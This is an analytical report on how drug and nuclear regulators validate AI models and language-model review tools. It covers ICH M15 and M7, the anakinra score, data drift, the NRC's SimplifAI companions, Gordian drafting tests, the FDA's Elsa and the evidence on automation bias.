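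ICH M15 also combines a model's influence with the consequence of a wrong decision, but it is less definite about the overall risk rating. When one factor is rated high and the other low, the company may base the overall rating on whichever matters more, but it has to justify its choice. A model like the vial checker, which the FDA rates as medium risk, could therefore be high risk under ICH M15.

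ICH M15 adds a separate rating, model impact, for how far the company's approach departs from what regulators normally expect. Using a simulation of children's responses to choose doses for a trial would depart less than using it to replace the trial. The guideline encourages validation on independent data and treats it as essential for some uses. It also recommends that companies write their analysis plan and technical criteria in advance, which makes it harder to choose criteria to fit the results.

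Under ICH M15, model influence is the "intended weight" of the model's results. If reviewers are supposed to treat a prediction as one of several lines of evidence but instead treat it as decisive, the company will have validated the model for a less demanding role than the one it plays, and the validation may be inadequate even if every test result is correct.

The EMA and FDA also agreed on ten principles in January 2026. EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026) calls for validation in proportion to risk, a clear context of use, traceable data and scheduled monitoring. One principle extends performance testing to the complete system, "including human-AI interactions". The principles contain no thresholds or procedures, so a company could accept all ten and still disagree with a reviewer about how many test cases are needed.

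### When predictions can replace a laboratory test

Another ICH guideline, M7, allows computer predictions in place of an experiment. Some impurities in medicines can damage DNA and so might cause cancer. The usual first check is the Ames test, in which a laboratory exposes bacteria to the chemical and looks for mutations. If a company has no Ames data, it may predict the result from the impurity's chemical structure.

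The company needs two complementary models. One applies rules experts wrote, such as a list of molecular fragments known to react with DNA, and the other finds statistical patterns in past test results. If neither raises an alert, the company can classify the impurity as non-mutagenic and do no further testing for mutagenicity. Otherwise it may have to run the laboratory test or keep the impurity below a strict limit.

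The models have high influence here because they replace the test. Regulators can accept this partly because developers can check the predictions against thousands of past test results. Using two kinds of model also reduces the risk of counting the same evidence twice, although both may rely on the same published tests and so have the same gaps.

ICH M7 also provides for expert review of the predictions. A reviewer might dismiss an alert because the drug itself contains the same fragment in the same setting and has tested negative. Or they might reject a reassuring prediction because the impurity contains an unusual fragment that neither model covers.

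*Use of in silico systems and expert knowledge for structure-based assessment* reports two surveys of drug companies, most of which relied mainly on a rule-based system. In every company, at least 78% of the compounds that the system predicted to be non-mutagenic really were. This figure, the negative predictive value, often rose above 90% when companies added expert review, a second type of model or both. An increase from 78% to over 90% reduces the number of mutagenic compounds in every 100 that appear safe from 22 to fewer than ten, but the surveys do not show how much of the improvement came from the experts.

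The figures also depend on the base rate. If 20% of a company's compounds were mutagenic, a model that called every compound safe would have a negative predictive value of 80%, so a regulator would need to know the models' recall as well.

Expert review can also settle cases the software leaves open. *The importance of expert review to clarify ambiguous situations for (Q)SAR predictions* compares performance before and after review on compounds that a workshop chose because they were likely to produce ambiguous predictions. One of its measures is coverage, the share of compounds that get a definite answer. For example, if software gave a definite answer for 12 of 20 compounds and got nine right, while experts answered all 20 and got 15 right, both would be 75% accurate on the compounds they answered, but the experts would have answered eight more. Because the workshop chose difficult compounds,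 its results can't show how much review would improve predictions for an ordinary set, where the models probably disagree less often.

A reviewer also cares less about a model's average accuracy than about whether it is right about the impurity under review. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that sets standards for chemical testing, has a checklist for assessing individual predictions as well as models. A reviewer can ask how the model performed on the most similar chemicals, and give the prediction little weight if there were no similar ones.

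### The anakinra score

The FDA used a machine-learned score for a narrower purpose in its emergency authorisation of anakinra for COVID-19 in November 2022. Anakinra is an anti-inflammatory drug that doctors already used for rheumatoid arthritis. The main evidence that it helped against COVID-19 came from SAVE-MORE, a randomised, placebo-controlled trial of 594 patients in hospital with pneumonia. The odds of a worse clinical outcome after 28 days were about 64% lower with anakinra than with placebo.

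The trial had admitted only patients with a high blood level of suPAR, a protein that signals a risk of severe respiratory failure. Some trials that did not select patients this way had found no benefit, so it mattered who received the drug. But American hospitals had no commercially available suPAR test, so the FDA needed another way to identify patients like those in the trial.

The solution was a score that machine learning helped to derive from patient data. Doctors count how many of eight criteria a patient meets, including an age of at least 75, severe pneumonia, a history of smoking and signs of kidney disease. A patient who meets three or more probably has a high suPAR level. Doctors can calculate the score at the bedside and see why a patient qualifies.

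IntuitionLabs describes the analysis of this score, SCORE2, as retrospective. The analysis compared the score with suPAR levels that researchers had already measured, so it can show how well the score identifies patients with high levels. A new trial in patients selected by the score would be stronger evidence, because some of those patients will have low suPAR levels and SAVE-MORE did not test the drug in such patients.

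Precision was therefore especially important. If 90 of every 100 patients who qualified had high suPAR levels, the trial's results would apply fairly directly to those 90 but not to the other 10. Low recall would instead exclude patients who might have benefited.

In the terms of the later draft guidance, the score had little influence on the judgement of whether anakinra worked, because the randomised trial addressed that. It had much more influence on the decision about who could receive the drug. An emergency authorisation also requires less proof than a full approval. The FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh its risks. The case supports using a score to apply trial results to patients when the original test is unavailable, but not using one in place of a trial.

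### Changes after validation

A model can pass every test and later become unreliable. The FDA uses the term "data drift" for a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives. If the vial manufacturer switched to slightly darker glass, for example, the cameras might miss more underfilled vials. The software would still report results in the same format and perhaps with the same apparent confidence.

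The manufacturer could detect the new glass immediately by monitoring the images, but staff would have to measure some vials to find out whether it affects accuracy. The FDA wants manufacturers to plan for this by deciding which performance measures to use, how often to check them and what would trigger a retest. If a change affects the model's performance, the manufacturer may have to repeat parts of the validation and notify the FDA.

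Updates can cause a similar problem even if average accuracy stays the same. If a model makes 50 errors on 1,000 test cases both before and after an update, its accuracy stays at 95%. But if only 20 of the errors are the same, the new version gets 30 cases wrong that the old one got right. A reviewer who had learned where the old version tended to fail would then check some of the wrong places. Regulators' own tools have this problem too, as when the FDA changed the model behind Elsa, its staff assistant.

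Rerunning the old test cases after each update is useful, but developers may gradually adjust the model to do well on them, so a company that frequently updates its model needs a supply of new cases. Further FDA guidance may address part of this problem. The drug centre's July agenda includes a document on software assurance for AI systems in manufacturing and clinical investigations (Eglovitch, 2026, *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*).

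### Compounds that nobody tested

Drift is easier to deal with when someone can collect the missing outcomes. Dunn and Beltran examine a case where those outcomes may never have existed. Drug chemists have long avoided certain molecular structures they suspected were toxic. Companies dropped these compounds before testing them thoroughly, so safety models have few or no examples of them. This is a form of the selective labels problem found in inspections. AI systems that design new molecules can now propose similar compounds.

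In the paper's hypothetical example, 8% of the compounds that chemists once proposed belonged to a suspect group, but only 1% of the fully tested ones did. A new AI generator takes 15% of its proposals from that group. If a safety model is right for 95% of other compounds but only 50% of suspect ones, its overall accuracy would fall from about 95% on the old test data to about 88% on the new proposals, even though its accuracy within each group stayed the same.

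Testers might not notice, because only ten of 1,000 fully tested compounds would belong to the suspect group. If the model were right about five of those ten, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy on that group would run from 19% to 81%. Statisticians can sometimes correct for such imbalances by giving underrepresented cases more weight. They can't do this if the old rule excluded every compound in the group, because there would be no results to reweight.

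The old rule may also have protected patients by keeping dangerous compounds out of development. Dunn and Beltran propose a framework, REGARD, that treats this as a separate problem. It applies when a new process returns significantly to chemistry the old rule excluded and the safety model has real authority over which compounds advance. Users ask whether past exclusions removed the outcome data needed to judge the model, and whether the old rule served a credible safety purpose that nothing now serves. Depending on the answers, they may need new experiments, independent confirmation or limits on what the model can decide.

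Liver damage illustrates the shortage of evidence. The paper cites a study of 51 compounds that a company had abandoned because of liver toxicity. Two laboratory tests together found problems with 38 of them, including 15 whose problems appeared only in a test using human liver tissue. Neither test found a problem with the other 13. The study suggests that records of abandoned compounds can reveal weaknesses in a model that its usual test data would not, although it did not establish that all 51 compounds would have harmed patients.

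Regulators should not automatically keep every old rule. For example, drugs that block a heart channel called hERG can cause a dangerous irregular heartbeat, so developers often avoid them. But the heart drug verapamil blocks hERG and carries a low risk, partly because it also blocks a calcium channel. Newer methods that measure several channels can identify such exceptions, so a company could relax the old rule if it showed that the newer method covered the same danger.

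REGARD is a proposal that depends on companies having recorded why they abandoned compounds. An avoided compound is not necessarily toxic, because many companies will have stopped for other reasons, such as cost or a failed synthesis. The gap in the data is less worrying if the new compound itself goes through thorough laboratory and animal testing, because the model then has little influence. It becomes more serious as regulators encourage companies to replace animal studies with computer models and other methods.

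The FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery, so it would not cover a company's use of a safety model to choose a molecule. It would apply if the company later submitted the model's prediction as safety evidence. A reviewer could then ask how many similar compounds were in the test data and, if there were few, whether earlier safety rules were the reason.

### The regulator's own tools

The draft guidance is written for companies, and there is no public sign that the FDA puts its internal tools through the same seven steps. The drug centre's AI Council, set up in 2024, provides some oversight of internal AI and also covers policy for industry. A Citizen Portal summary of an agency meeting describes pilots in which experienced users test prompts against past reviews and staff run AI alongside the traditional review. This is a sensible way to validate a tool because the traditional review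 gives staff an answer to compare with the AI's.

It is less clear who makes sure this happens across the agency. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reports that the number of AI uses the FDA disclosed rose 148% between 2024 and 2025. Makary and the chief AI officer have since left. Tala Fakhouri, a former FDA official whom the draft guidance lists as a contact, told Bilodeau that the leadership and governance of agency-wide AI efforts were now unclear.

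An agency has reasons to test some internal tools less strictly. A reviewer who gets an AI summary of a clinical trial still has the full trial report, and the agency has no commercial interest in a favourable result. The summary has little influence if the reviewer reads the safety data anyway, but if they read only the summary, an omitted death could affect the decision as much as an error in the company's own evidence. The agency's tools can also spread errors more widely. A company's faulty model may affect one application, whereas a summariser that omits an important finding from 2% of documents would do so about 100 times in 5,000.

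The draft guidance exempts companies' use of AI for internal workflows and resource allocation, but only if it does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results. By that standard, the FDA's use of AI to select "low-risk" plants for one-day inspections would not be exempt, because a wrong selection could mean missing a serious manufacturing problem. The FDA would need to define the tool's context of use and test its selections against full inspections. It could publish the results, much as it expects companies to provide a credibility report on request.

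## Language models in licence and product reviews

Many of the tools that agencies give their staff are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text to write new text on request. A language model may give a reviewer four pages of fluent prose, and noticing a wrong figure or a missing paragraph in them is harder than comparing a toxicity model's score with a laboratory result.

### What the tools do to a file

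Reviewers can ask a language model to find passages in an application, compare it with the rules, summarise it, point out gaps or draft part of the review. Applicants can use similar tools to write the application. Most of these tasks begin with a search, because a model that relies only on its training data may describe a typical reactor instead of the one in the file. In this approach, called retrieval-augmented generation, the software splits the documents into chunks, often a page or two long, and converts each into a list of numbers, as the NRC's researchers did with inspection findings. It then finds the chunks closest to the request and passes them to the model, which uses them to write an answer.

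The search may return the wrong passage, and the model may misread the right one or fill a gap with something it learned elsewhere. If the answer cites its sources, a reviewer can check its claims against them, but the citations don't show whether the answer omits relevant information.

Omissions can depend on settings that the reader never sees. Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026) tested a Microsoft drafting tool at Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*. They had it describe a test facility's main structures and changed one search setting at a time. When neighbouring chunks of source text did not overlap, the draft did not reliably reach the structures at the end of the list. With a loose relevance threshold, the draft included plausible features, such as decontamination facilities, that had no clear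 basis in the documents. With the strictest threshold, it omitted the wind and snow loads. The researchers judged these effects by reading a few samples, so chance may explain some of them. Still, a reviewer who saw only the finished text would have no reason to suspect that a setting had caused an omission.

### Companions for power uprates

The NRC's main tool of this kind is SimplifAI, a chatbot for its staff. According to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026), the agency launched it in August 2025. It runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents instead of the web. In March 2026, most of the agency's other AI uses were still pilots.

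Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes specialised versions called companions. A power uprate allows an existing reactor to run at a higher power than its current licence permits. The review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 technical branches, and the NRC wants to finish it in under 12 months.

Each companion combines standing instructions, a curated set of documents and preset prompts. Because the prompts are preset, project managers ask the same question in the same words, and the agency can test a prompt once and reuse it. Curating the documents makes answers easier to trace, but a companion cannot find a document that the curators left out.

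Project managers use their companion to check whether an application contains the required elements and to write a one-page summary of the plant and the proposed changes. The technical reviewers' companion compares the application with earlier ones, checks it against questions the NRC asked past applicants, and extracts the relevant parts of the plant's licence. Staff have been testing its prompts on current applications.

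These checks are better at finding missing information than errors. Suppose a higher steam flow would make a pipe support vibrate in a way that no earlier uprate did, but the application's vibration analysis assumed the wrong flow. The application passes the completeness check because it has a section on vibration. Comparing it with old questions doesn't reveal the error either, because no past applicant was asked about that support. An engineer would have to notice the wrong assumption.

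One of the project managers' prompts has the companion sort the application's technical sections into three bins under the NRC's graded approach, which is meant to match the effort of a review to the importance of the subject. The sorting therefore affects how much attention an engineer gives each section. The companion must also explain each choice and name the criterion it used. Nakanishi lists this screening among tasks for a companion useful for "routine, administrative" work, but a section in the wrong bin could get a lighter review, much as a factory with a mistakenly low risk score could miss an inspection. The explanations make the sorting easier to check if someone who knows the subject reads them.

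### Faster reviews and missed problems

In June 2026 Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer and deputy chief AI officer, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews, by months according to the headline of the article by Graham. To show how much of the saving came from AI, the agency would have to compare similar reviews done with and without it. Reviews were already getting faster for other reasons. The August 2025 version of NRC's *Licensing Efficiencies* reported new reactor reviews finishing ahead of schedule in the same month that SimplifAI launched. In a later version, NRC gives these times:

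| Review | Planned | Actual |
|---|---:|---:|
| Kairos Hermes 1 construction permit | 21 months | 18 months |
| Kairos Hermes 2 construction permit | 14 months | 10 months |
| Abilene Christian University research reactor construction permit | 22 months | 21 months |
| NuScale US460 design approval | 24 months | 22 months |
| TerraPower Kemmerer 1 construction permit | 27 months | 18 months |

The NRC finished the first four reviews before SimplifAI existed. Hermes 2 also closely resembled Hermes 1 in design, so staff could reuse much of their earlier work. AI may have saved months on later reviews, but a shorter review alone is not enough to show that it did.

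The time saved also doesn't measure what reviewers missed. The NRC's performance measures for licensing cover schedules and resources. One budget measure requires that no more than 20% of licensing activities deviate by more than 10% from the planned time or resources. A review that finished on time because nobody noticed a flawed calculation would count as a success. Nakanishi's lessons from the uprate companions cover staff expectations, curated data and vetted prompts, but don't include a count of errors or missed problems.

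The NRC has the material to produce such a count. It could give a companion the original versions of past uprate applications and check whether the companion generates the questions that led applicants to correct something. If reviewers had asked 30 such questions and the companion generated 27 of them, its recall would be 90%, and engineers could examine what the other three had in common. This would still leave out problems that the original reviewers also missed, but the agency could test for those by inserting some realistic errors.

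### A 208-page chapter in a day

Applicants have been testing language models in their own work. In March, the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Gordian, a tool from the company Everstar, had converted a preliminary safety analysis for a generic gas-cooled reactor into the equivalent of part of an NRC licence application. The analysis had been written for the department's own authorisation process. The department said Gordian produced the 208-page document in one day, work that normally takes a team four to six weeks.

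An expert then checked the document for accuracy, consistency and missing information. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News (*The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026) that the expert had found the results "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document". Revision 0 is the first issue of an engineering document, which its authors expect to correct. That is a good result for a day's work, but it does not mean the chapter was ready to support a licence.

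The spokesperson also said that the tool needed to get better at distinguishing a parameter's safety limits from its operating range. Suppose coolant normally leaves a reactor at 700 to 750°C and must never exceed 800°C. A draft that gave 750°C as the safety limit could cause needless shutdowns, and one that gave 800°C as the top of the normal range could let operators run the reactor with no safety margin. Both numbers would appear in the source documents, so a reviewer who checked only that each figure appeared there would miss the mistake. The department described Gordian's output in its announcement as "computed and verified, not inferred", which is hard to reconcile with this weakness.

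The one-day figure covers only generating the chapter. Experts had already written the source documents and the detailed instructions for each step, and an expert had to review the result. If checking and correcting the chapter took a team three weeks, the total saving would be between one and three weeks. Later applications could reuse the instructions, so the saving might grow.

Gordian also identified missing and inconsistent information in its sources, which may be more useful than the speed. An applicant who learns of a gap before submitting can fill it before the NRC asks. In March the department was still developing a scoring rubric for the tool and planning a second AI agent to check its documents against NRC guidance.

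### The same task with newer models

The Idaho test gives more detail about errors. The Microsoft tool used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, because the government cloud did not yet allow newer models. The tool drafted a chapter on a hypothetical gas-cooled reactor in a test facility that can host reactors producing up to 20 megawatts of heat.

The source documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. In the comparison with other models, the tool's draft gave the limit as 10,500, so a building that leaked 8,000 would wrongly pass. Safety analysts who read the whole chapter found that it described boric acid control and emergency core cooling systems, which belong to other types of reactor. The chapter also gave a power of 600 megawatts, 30 times what the facility could host.

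Sinha Roy and colleagues then gave one section to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, and scored all three from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent):

| | Microsoft tool with GPT-4o | GPT-5.2 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

Both newer models gave the leak rate correctly. GPT-5.2 had a perfect factual score, but its draft did not mention the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down in an emergency. Checking each sentence in the draft for errors would not have revealed this omission.

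The comparison covers one section about one hypothetical reactor, so a score of 5 doesn't measure how often a model makes errors. A model that made one serious error in every 20 sections would still produce a clean section 95% of the time. Still, the gap between the models is large enough to show that GPT-4o's mistakes are a poor guide to how newer models perform. OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Agencies may not benefit immediately because they have to wait for approved versions. The government cloud was due to retire GPT-4o at the end of March 2026 and replace it with GPT-5.1, which was already several months old.

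The analysts estimated that the GPT-4o draft would still save about half the time needed to write the chapter. Nobody tested this estimate by having one team write the chapter with the tool and another without it.

### Elsa at the FDA

The FDA launched Elsa, a language-model assistant for its whole staff, in June 2025. Staff could use it for tasks such as summarising reports of side effects and comparing drug labels. In July, current and former employees told CNN that Elsa had invented studies and misrepresented real ones. They also said that it could not access many of the documents reviewers needed, including companies' submissions. The agency's leaders replied that staff did not have to use it.

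These accounts show that the early version made serious errors, but not how often it made them. Ten invented studies would be alarming in 100 answers, but much less so in 100,000. Invented studies are among the easier errors to catch, because a reviewer who looks for the study will not find it. The same check would miss a summary that cites a real trial but leaves out two cases of liver failure.

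The FDA changed Elsa's underlying model in 2026, and version 4.0 is connected to agency data. Reports from 2025 therefore describe a system with a different model and much less access to evidence. Connecting Elsa to agency data should reduce invented references because it can look up a document instead of recalling one, and a reviewer can open the same document. The connection also makes Elsa more useful for reviews, so an error is more likely to affect a decision than when staff mainly used it for emails and meeting notes.

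Neither the FDA nor the NRC appears to have published a current error rate for its assistant on regulatory work. The FDA could start by asking version 4.0 the questions that produced invented studies in 2025, to see whether the known faults remain. To estimate how often the tool fails now, the agency would need to test it on a fresh sample of completed reviews in which experts had already established the important findings, and count omissions as well as false statements.

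### When applicant and regulator share an error

A regulator's review is supposed to catch the applicant's mistakes, but this is harder if both sides use tools that make the same mistakes. Gordian had access to the NRC's public document system, and SimplifAI also answers from NRC documents. The Idaho tool and SimplifAI both used OpenAI models. If a table in an old NRC report is ambiguous, an applicant's tool could misread an operating range as a safety limit. The regulator's tool could then misread the table the same way and find that the application agrees with it.

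Suppose an application contains 20 serious errors and the regulator's tool normally catches 80% of such errors. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the applicant's tool, it catches 16 and leaves four for the human reviewers to find. But if ten of the errors come from misreadings that the regulator's tool repeats, it catches none of those and eight of the other ten, leaving 12. Reviewers could not tell this from the tool's 80% recall on ordinary test cases.

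No one knows how often real tools make the same errors on licensing documents. Shared errors predate AI, since engineers for the applicant and the regulator may have learned from the same textbooks or copied from the same earlier application. Language models could make these errors more common if a few companies supply most of the industry and its regulators. The NRC has tested models from OpenAI and Google, and using a different supplier from the applicant might help, but both models could still misread an ambiguous table. To check an important figure, an engineer can return to the original design data or repeat the calculation.

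The NRC could measure the overlap by collecting errors that experts have found in AI-written drafts and checking how many its own tool detects. The reviewing agent that the Department of Energy plans for Gordian should be tested the same way. If the agent tends to accept Gordian's mistakes, its approval would add little to a draft's credibility.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) proposes AI agents that would handle exchanges between applicants and the NRC. An analysis of more than 1,200 documents from advanced reactor applications found no "blocking" issue in 95% of interactions, and the agents would resolve these routine exchanges. Dave estimates that a review would take 15 months and cost $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for a NuScale review around 2020. These are the project's own figures, not results from NRC reviews, and the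 comparison is out of date because the NRC approved NuScale's later design in 22 months.

The proposal also depends on recognising the other 5%, so the agents' recall on blocking issues is far more important than their overall accuracy.

### The case for a ban

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, wants the US government to ban the use of AI in nuclear permitting. Its *Ban the Use of AI in the Nuclear-Energy Permitting Process* argues that even minute errors could compromise safety thresholds and lead to catastrophe. Guerra and Khlaaf (2025) make the fuller case in *Fission for Algorithms*, which the institute published.

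Guerra and Khlaaf's figures on accuracy are the weakest part of their case. They cite a test in which GPT-4o and a Claude model of the same period answered fewer than half of the factual questions correctly. OpenAI chose those questions because its earlier models tended to get them wrong. The models also had to answer from memory, whereas a reviewer's assistant can consult the relevant documents. Guerra and Khlaaf also contrast these scores with the 95–99% reliability expected of nuclear systems, but the share of test questions a model answers correctly is not comparable to the share of attempts on which a pump starts.

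Citing reports from 2025, they add that newer models make up more information than older ones. The Idaho comparison suggests the opposite for work with documents, since both newer models were much more accurate than GPT-4o. But GPT-4o was not yet obsolete in government when the institute published its case in November 2025, as Idaho was still testing it three months later.

Their argument that carefully checking AI drafts could take longer than writing them has held up better. They cite a study in which AI tools made experienced programmers 19% slower. The study concerned programming with tools from early 2025, so it does not show that licensing would slow down. But the programmers believed the tools had made them about 20% faster, which is a good reason to time the work before relying on the Idaho analysts' estimate of a 50% saving.

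Guerra and Khlaaf's best argument is that the purpose of licensing is for those who create a risk to understand and control it, and that writing the documents is a means to that end. An engineer who works out why a cooling system is adequate may discover that it isn't. Even if a model writes a correct explanation, the applicant has the document without having done the thinking. The Idaho report gives this concern some support by presenting it as an advantage that people who were not nuclear safety specialists produced the draft. Guerra and Khlaaf also cite a NASA review that found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. The review warned that automating the work changes the human's role in ways that might "set the human up to fail".

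The Department of Energy says that "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate". FedScoop reported that Nicholas Buggs, the NRC's chief enterprise architect, said of the agency's subject experts that "they're there with you the whole time". The NRC says it does not force staff to use SimplifAI. These principles for using the tools are reasonable, but only evidence can show whether experts catch the errors, which depends partly on how the agency organises the review.

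The department also claims more about performance than its tests support. It says a study by its reactor innovation centre showed that AI could cut both document preparation and regulatory review by as much as 50% while improving accuracy. The centre's February evaluation at Idaho only estimated the saving in document preparation and did not test regulatory review. The GPT-4o draft in that evaluation was less accurate than the analysts wanted.

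A complete ban would treat very different uses alike. If an NRC engineer uses a search tool to find a forgotten report of cracked welds, the tool adds evidence, and the engineer can read the report. If an applicant has a model write its hazard analysis, the model may replace the reasoning that the licence depends on. The argument about the purpose of licensing applies strongly to writing the analysis and hardly at all to searching for reports. Current evidence is too limited to justify relying on AI drafts without full expert review, but it doesn't show that better searching makes reactors less safe.

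### Deadlines and fewer experts

How much expert review a draft receives depends on how much time experts have. Executive Order 14300, the May 2025 order behind the NRC's new rules, requires the NRC to set fixed deadlines for licensing decisions of no more than 18 months for new reactors and 12 months for extending the life of existing ones. Murphy (2026) reports in *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027* that the administration wants to quadruple US nuclear capacity by 2050.

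*Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the NRC also had a net loss of about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement. Congress had given the NRC new powers to hire directly and pay more, but by July 2026 the agency had used neither, though it had awarded $335,000 in bonuses to 18 employees. The planning tool meant to identify its most critical shortages was also late.

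The decline in NRC staff has slowed. The agency hired 72 people and lost 357 in the first nine months of fiscal year 2026, but in the last three of those months it hired 55 and lost 68. New engineers will not immediately replace retired ones who remember why the agency once rejected a certain design. A language model can help them find the reasons for that decision if someone wrote them down.

Suppose a technical branch has five engineers and 24 months for a set of reviews, or 120 engineer-months. If one engineer retires and the deadline is shortened to 18 months, it has 72 engineer-months, 40% less. If the workload stays the same, engineers who once used an AI summary to decide where to start reading may now use it to decide what not to read, to save time. The model would then have more influence on the reviews, although nobody has validated it for that role.

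The deadline need not have this effect. If AI saves an engineer 50 hours of searching and formatting, the engineer can spend them on the difficult calculations. The NRC could check whether this is happening by recording how many hours reviewers spend on the underlying analysis before and after they adopt a tool. FedScoop reports that senators questioned the agency at a budget hearing about the risks of faster licensing at a time of high attrition.

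The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards might catch some of what staff miss, despite its narrower focus. According to the NRC's *732nd Meeting Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* (2026), the executive order led the committee to concentrate on its statutory duties and on issues that are "unique, novel, and noteworthy". One member, Matthew Sunseri, said the committee now spent much less time on the staff's safety evaluations and that its letters seemed "as good as they've ever been". Another, Scott Palmtag, said its job was to look at the whole safety case independently, rather than to check or duplicate the staff's work.

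Because the committee now focuses on novel or noteworthy issues, it is less likely to notice if a staff AI tool misreads a routine limit. But members who work directly from the application are not exposed to errors in an AI summary prepared for staff, so they provide a partly independent check on the largest safety questions. An error in the application itself could still mislead them.

The NRC is also revising 47 regulations and 71 guidance documents, according to a September letter to its chairman published by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). The letter asks whether the agency has assessed the combined effect on safety and what part the safety committee played. The revisions affect the uprate companions too, because these tools compare applications with precedents and past questions, many of which rest on the old rules. Nakanishi's team is already asking which of those questions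 are still necessary. Until staff update the curated documents, a companion could report that an application meets a requirement that no longer exists, or fail to check for one that has just come into force.

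## How AI output changes expert judgement

Agencies that use AI tools usually promise to keep experts in charge. That improves accuracy only if experts with the final say decide better than a formula would alone, and in many fields they do not.

### When formulas beat experts

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of making a prediction from facts about a person. An expert could weigh the facts mentally, or a clerk could put them into a formula. In about 20 studies, the formula always did at least as well as the expert. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the comparison to 136 studies. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in 64, and the expert was clearly better in eight. A gap such as 60% correct against 50% counted as clearly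 better.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average, however experienced the experts were. Most of the studies it analysed gave the experts all the information used in the formula, and more. The eight studies that favoured experts had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a type of prediction that experts should keep.

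A 1941 study tested a 30-item scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the items were psychiatrists' impressions of the patient. The scale put about 81% of 343 patients in the correct one of five outcome categories, compared with 45% for the psychiatric staff's predictions. The staff's observations were evidently useful, but a fixed rule combined them better than the staff did. A regulator could divide the work in the same way, with engineers rating the condition of each component and a formula turning the ratings into an inspection priority.

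Formulas are also consistent, whereas experts often disagree, as Chicago's food inspectors did about critical violations. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed six experienced Norwegian endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. Before they used AI, individual doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 12% to 37% of their examinations. Some of that gap probably reflects differences between their patients. But disagreement limits accuracy. If two reviewers give opposite yes-or-no answers in 30% of cases, one of them is wrong in each of those cases, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%.

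Grove and Meehl argue that an organisation using both experts and formulas still has to choose between them when they disagree. A dental school, for example, can't both admit and reject the same applicant. This is their answer to the common claim that organisations should use both because the two complement each other. An agency that always gives its experts the final say sides with them in every disagreement, so it should have a reason to think they are right more often than the formula in those cases.

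### Which regulatory decisions suit a formula

To build and test a formula, an agency needs many similar cases, outcomes that show which predictions were right, and conditions stable enough for old cases to resemble new ones. Regulatory decisions differ greatly on all three:

| Decision | Many similar cases? | Clear outcomes? | Stable conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which workplaces to inspect for injuries | Yes | Mostly, since employers report injuries | Mostly |
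| Whether an impurity would fail the Ames test for mutations | Yes | Yes | Only for familiar chemistry |
| Which possible side effects to investigate | Yes, about 1,200 a year at the EMA | Often not, since few closed cases get a definite answer | Partly, since drugs and reporting habits change |
| Whether a new reactor design is safe enough | No | No, since accidents are too rare | No |

There is a strong case for using formulas to make the first two decisions. For example, choosing workplaces by a simple four-year average of injuries achieved most of the simulated gain. Grove and Meehl suggest that a clinic test a formula developed elsewhere by counting its correct and incorrect predictions over a few hundred cases. An inspectorate could do that in a year or two.

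No tested formula exists for judging reactor designs, but experts may not judge them well either, because they learn from feedback and get almost none about core damage. The case for leaving this decision to them is that they can examine an unfamiliar mechanism, explain their reasoning and answer for the result.

Decisions involve value judgements as well as predictions. Hermstrüwer (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Decisions Under Uncertainty*, argues that machine learning can make agencies more effective and expose biases in officials' decisions. But the law must also address the value judgements built into a model, such as how to weigh one kind of error against another.

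### Following the system when it is wrong

Most agencies show the model's output to an expert rather than relying on only one of them, and seeing the output changes how the expert works. Automation bias leads people to make errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it, and errors of commission, where they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA from the late 1990s, measured both. Eighty students did a simulated flying task in which they had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges never were. The average numbers of correct responses were:

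| Events | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---:|---:|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 that the aid failed to announce | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 on which the aid gave a wrong instruction | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

With the aid, the students gave five more correct responses overall. They gained 11 where the aid was right and lost about six on the 12 events where it gave no output or was wrong. The aid would still have made things worse if a mistake on one of those 12 events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88. Regulators should take this possibility seriously, because an AI system is more likely to miss unusual hazards than familiar ones, and the agency may have no other safeguard against unusual hazards.

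Professionals make these errors too. Stein (2026) reviews evidence from medicine, aviation and the military in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, written for the Breakthrough Institute, a US research group. In one set of simulator studies, pilots shut down an engine because of a false automated alert after saying they would not. Reviews of the research find that experts are generally less prone to automation bias than novices but not immune.

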